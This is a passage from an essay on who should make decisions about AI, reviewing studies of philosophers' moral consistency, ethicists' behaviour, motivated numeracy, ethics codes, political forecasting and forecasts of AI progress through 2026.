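A critic who thinks engineers would make a bad decision still has to show that another group would make a better one, or has a better right to make it. Officials have a mandate, but they may not understand the system and may be thinking about the next election. Ethicists can reason correctly from a false technical premise. Voters have to live with the results, but few have time to study every question. Ignorance can also be misleading evidence of poor judgement, since Estlund notes that parents do badly when pollsters quiz them about raising children.

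In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that a purely technical approach to AI safety is inadequate. They held that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks matter and whose values AI should follow. Their argument doesn't settle who should decide instead.

Some AI company staff have reached similar conclusions. Jacob Coxon did not want private companies to decide alone whether to build superintelligent AI, and Dario Amodei left military decisions to the Pentagon even though he refused to let it use Claude for two purposes. Anthropic's refusal determined only what Anthropic would do, because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. A sole supplier that set such conditions would in effect be making military policy.

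## Experiments and forecasting records that test experts' judgement

Peter Singer thought that moral philosophers' training gives them an advantage in ethics. Psychologists can test chess players by counting wins, but they have no agreed list of right answers for marking moral judgements, so they have to test for other qualities a good judge should have.

Consistency is an obvious test of ethical judgement. Someone who calls an act right on Monday and the same act wrong on Tuesday was mistaken at least once. A good judge's answer also shouldn't depend on irrelevant framing, such as whether a question mentions the people who will die or the people who will survive. Some researchers have instead studied whether people who study ethics behave better. Political judgement is easier to test, because researchers can compare forecasts with what happened.

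None of these tests measures whether anyone's moral views are correct. A person can apply a mistaken moral view consistently, fail to live by a correct one, or predict a law's effects accurately and still be wrong about whether it is fair.

### Order and framing effects among philosophers

In the trolley problem, a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody could save them by switching it onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. In another, they could do so by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Many people think switching is acceptable but pushing is not.

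The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people are given such cases affects their judgements. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it did two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions under which expertise would help.

For a follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switching a runaway trolley to another track averaged 3.2 when it came first, but 4.2 when it came after a case of pushing someone or dropping them through a trapdoor. Of the people who saw switching first, 24%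 rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45% of those who saw pushing first.

The order of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when switching came first, and 56% did when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

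Everybody saw both kinds of case within a few minutes. If comparing switching with the hiker case gives people a good reason to judge switching more harshly, as a philosopher might argue, those who saw switching first should have learned this too, and the two groups should have reached similar conclusions.

The follow-up also included a well-known test of framing. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that programme A would save 200 of them, while programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people would die under programme A. The table shows how many participants chose the gamble, programme B, in the first problem of this kind they saw, which concerned either the disease or a nuclear accident.

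| Group | When the options mentioned deaths | When the options mentioned people saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This group took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order and framing effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say this surprised them.

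People's answers may have been sensible if they read the numbers as minimums. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "600 will die" could mean at least 600. On that reading, it makes sense to gamble only in the second version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because the effect should then have been just as strong in the second problem each person saw, but it was weaker. Experts on framing would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

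*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later paper by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports slightly better results for philosophers. It tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant effect. But the disease problem still swayed the philosophers, and their advantage across all five cases was small enough to be due to chance. In a later comment, one of the two researchers acknowledged that even the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

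Philosophers do reason well in other ways. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. But they also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the disease framing than college students were, so skill at analysis evidently doesn't guarantee consistent judgement about risking lives.

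These experiments are not specifically about AI researchers. They matter mainly because they weaken one argument for having ethicists make the moral decisions instead. But people answered the puzzles online, alone and in about a minute. An ethicist who spends three months on a company's release policy, while colleagues object to every draft, might avoid mistakes that the participants had no time to catch.

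### Whether ethicists behave better

If studying ethics made people behave better, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about their moral views and behaviour. The researchers also checked some of the behaviour directly, for instance by looking up voting records and sending professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. The last row of the table comes from these emails, and the other rows from the survey.

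| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating mammals was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to students' emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it the night before. They voted 1.1 times a year, as often as other philosophers and professors outside philosophy.

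The charity results show why it is useful to check behaviour directly rather than rely on what professors say about themselves. Half of the questionnaires came with a promise to give $10 to charity if the professor replied. Among ethicists, the response rate was 59% both with and without the promise. The promise seemed to raise the response rate only among the other philosophers, the group who said they gave the least to charity.

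*The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), a review by the same two philosophers, covers 18 measures of ethicists' conduct, including slamming doors at conferences and leaving rubbish behind. Fifteen showed no statistically significant difference, and the results for charity depended on the comparison group. The remaining measure suggested worse behaviour by ethicists, because ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries (8.5% against 5.7%), though nobody knows who took them. Across about 18,000 observations from 17 of the measures, ethicists broke the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%.

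This is strong evidence against a large difference in everyday conduct. It is weaker evidence about whether studying ethics changes anyone, because people who worry that they behave badly might be drawn to ethics and then improve until they are average. Most of the measures were also chosen for convenience, and returning a library book is very different from refusing an order. Schwitzgebel and Rust note that they didn't test whether ethicists are better at resisting authority or a false ideology, which is what matters most when an employer asks for something wrong.

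Other teams have since repeated the survey. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) reports answers from 368 professors in mainland China, about 8% of those contacted. On most issues the ethicists' moral views didn't differ significantly from other professors'. They held stricter views on vegetarianism and on paying membership fees to academic societies, and their reported behaviour was consistent with those views. The paper also describes a survey in German-speaking countries in which ethicists generally behaved no better but reported eating less meat. Ethical reflection may therefore affect some habits but not others.

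### Numerate people and politically charged data

AI researchers are unusually good with numbers, which ought to help them judge evidence about policy. But an experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, suggests that skill with numbers can also help people defend what they already believe.

In spring 2013 the team tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults and then gave them a table of results to interpret. Some people saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream.

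| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't use it, so patients did worse with the cream. Most people look only at the top row, see that 223 patients got better and 75 didn't, and wrongly conclude that the cream works. Others make the same mistake by comparing the 223 with the 107 who got better without the cream. The team chose the numbers so that only people who compared the two rates would get the right answer.

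Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The team swapped the column headings for half of the people in each version, so that the correct conclusion was that the cream worked or that the ban reduced crime.

More numerate people did much better on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, their accuracy depended on whether the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

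Suppose, for example, that a numerate supporter of gun control glances at the table, and it seems to show that the ban increased crime. She doesn't want that to be true, so she works out the rates and finds that the ban reduced crime. If the figures had been reversed, so that the ban seemed to reduce crime but actually increased it, she might have stopped at the first glance and got it wrong. A less numerate person can't work out the rates as easily, so wanting a different answer helps them less.

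Kahan and colleagues argue that this can be reasonable for each individual. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but they could lose friends by holding the wrong one. The argument applies less well to a safety tester at an AI company, because a tester's mistake can affect whether a dangerous model is released. But the tester also has colleagues, a salary and perhaps shares, which can all give them a reason to prefer one answer.

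The evidence that numeracy worsens the bias is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. The margins of error were about 14 points on the 45-point gap and 10 points on the 25-point gap. The 20-point difference between the gaps therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

Later tests have had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias, but Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a fair test of it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tried a modified version of the experiment on 746 Western Europeans, using immigration instead of guns. They found that politics affected how people read the data, but did not find that it divided numerate people more. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical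 ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

The evidence as a whole gives good reason to doubt that skill with numbers protects anyone from bias, though it doesn't support the idea that clever people are especially biased. People who expect engineers to be more objective about politics assume that this skill does protect them. A version for AI researchers could present the same table of safety results as a test of their employer's model or of a rival's. If they read the table correctly more often when it favoured their employer, the bias would resemble the one among industry toxicologists, but it could be measured against a right answer.

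### Ethics codes and ethics teaching

Companies and professional societies often try to improve engineers' decisions by giving them a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, updated its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. It intends the code to be "a basis for ethical decision making".

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers adapted most of the dilemmas from questions programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.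 The rest read that the backbone was the ACM code, and were shown a short version of it.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked what students did on the website, and the result did not change when they left out the two who had barely looked at the code.

The test could easily have missed a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points could be due to chance. On a dilemma about users' data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who didn't, and even that gap wasn't significant. All the participants had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies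 in other fields in which codes reduced unethical decisions, and others in which codes had no effect.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Judging by the response counts, 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write software that evades a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing. Remembering a real case may have made the harm more vivid to them than a principle would, but they might also have remembered the scandal because they already cared about such things.

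Teaching ethics takes longer than having people read a code of ethics, and may have more effect. At the University of Toronto, Horton and colleagues added ethics modules to computer science courses and compared the students with others who hadn't taken them. They reported in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022) that the modules made students more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with ethical issues. But students can become more confident without getting better at dealing with those issues.

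The best evidence that an ethics class can change behaviour comes from an experiment in philosophy courses, in which Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% in the other group. The experiment used purchase records, which are better evidence than stated intentions, and because topics were assigned at random, students' own choice of topic can't explain the difference.

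However, students can easily act on a new belief when they buy lunch, because they pay for it themselves and nobody else has to agree. The engineer who resigned over flood insurance needed his client and his manager to agree, and an ethics course couldn't have guaranteed their agreement.

### How well political experts forecast

The standard test of political judgement is the study in psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a government would fall. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades and compared them with what happened.

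To score such forecasts, researchers often square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, eight of which happen. Someone who gives every event an 80% chance gets an average score of 0.16. Someone who is certain that all ten will happen gets a worse score, 0.20, because they were overconfident. Someone who always answers 50%, which takes no knowledge of the events, gets 0.25.

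Tetlock's experts forecast only slightly better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own subject than in others. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

This result complicates the usual complaint that engineers should leave politics to the experts. If years of studying politics add little accuracy, an AI researcher who hasn't studied it may forecast political events almost as well as someone who has. But the result is no reason to expect the researcher to forecast better. Experts in politics can also know a great deal that a forecasting score doesn't measure, such as how to draft a law that a court will uphold.

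Some people do forecast politics well. American intelligence agencies later funded a tournament in which Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate probability forecasts across many subjects. Most were not specialists in what they forecast. They made careful estimates, updated them often and kept track of their mistakes.

### Forecasts of AI progress

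Superforecasters have beaten specialists on other subjects, but so far not on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to make forecasts and try to change each other's minds. They mostly failed to persuade each other. At the end, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

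Nobody can score those estimates yet, but in 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions on various subjects. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

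The check found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the AI experts' better understanding of the technology doesn't show that they are also right about extinction. A maths score depends mainly on the model, whereas extinction would also depend on what companies, armies and governments did over 75 years.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. One question, which caused a dispute, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

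Critics reasonably objected that the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. The average forecast would be 23% if every expert felt certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", but also if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. In the first case, nobody expects the panel to conclude that progress was rapid. The wording lets the institute settle a vague question, but a plain probability would need a question with a clearer outcome.

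Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of forecasts. Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in LEAP, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

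| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
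| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row comes from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their forecast was off by almost 28 years on a question about their own technology. Todd also did badly, giving such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks he made two general mistakes. He hadn't expected the faster progress of 2024 to last, and he hadn't realised that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

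Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares that year's results with the median forecasts from an earlier survey. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. Forecasters may have been good at predicting one year ahead but much worse at predicting two, or they may have done better on tests where they could extrapolate from recent scores.

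### Why company leaders did well

Company leaders may have forecast well because of technical understanding, inside information or luck. They had seen unreleased models and knew how much computing power their companies had ordered. Someone with the same information but no technical training might have forecast almost as well. The researchers who said 2054 had technical training, but most of them lacked that inside information.

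Leaders also have a commercial reason to be optimistic about AI. Because progress was faster than almost anyone expected, optimists would have looked good even if they knew nothing. A large number of correct forecasts isn't much evidence of skill either, because the forecasts may all depend on the same trend. Suppose an optimist forecasts ten benchmarks more accurately than a pessimist. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of doing so by tossing coins would be one in 1,024. But if one underlying trend drives all ten, the optimist has in effect been right only once, and the chance is closer to one in two.

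A fairer test of the leaders would include a period when progress slowed, to see whether they noticed. It would also score every forecast they made, because people remember a chief executive's bold prediction more readily if it comes true. The groups Todd compared had also often answered different questions.

Still, in both the persuasion tournament and Todd's comparison, AI experts predicted AI's capabilities better than superforecasters did. Being close to the technology probably helped them, whether through skill or information, and that is a good reason to listen to people who build AI when they predict what it will soon be able to do.

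### Forecasts of laws and institutions

Being right about a model's abilities doesn't show that someone can foresee what people will do with it. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, slightly overestimated the pace of technical progress but greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for the technology. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

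Most forecasters did well on one social question. They expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little. This is weak evidence of political judgement, because it is usually safe to forecast that an economy won't change much soon.

None of these tests scored AI researchers as a group on how well they foresee laws, regulation or the conduct of companies, but some individuals have published relevant records. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* covered propaganda and censorship as well as technology, and he evaluated it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions and by 2026 had counted 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses since 2018.

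Both deserve credit for checking, which most commentators never do. But someone who chooses the questions can make them easy or hard, so a hit rate of 48% means little by itself. Predicting that Congress will pass no major AI law next year is much easier than naming the month in which it will pass one. One forecaster's record also can't show how well a profession forecasts, especially when he is well known because an earlier forecast turned out well.

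A proper test would ask AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters the same political questions, then compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known. It could ask whether Congress will protect AI whistleblowers by the end of 2027, or whether OpenAI will still give independent evaluators employee-like access a year after Altman promised it. Researchers at OpenAI might do well on the second question because they know the people involved. To find out whether their technical expertise also helped, the test should include the company's lawyers and accountants, who know the same people but don't build the models.
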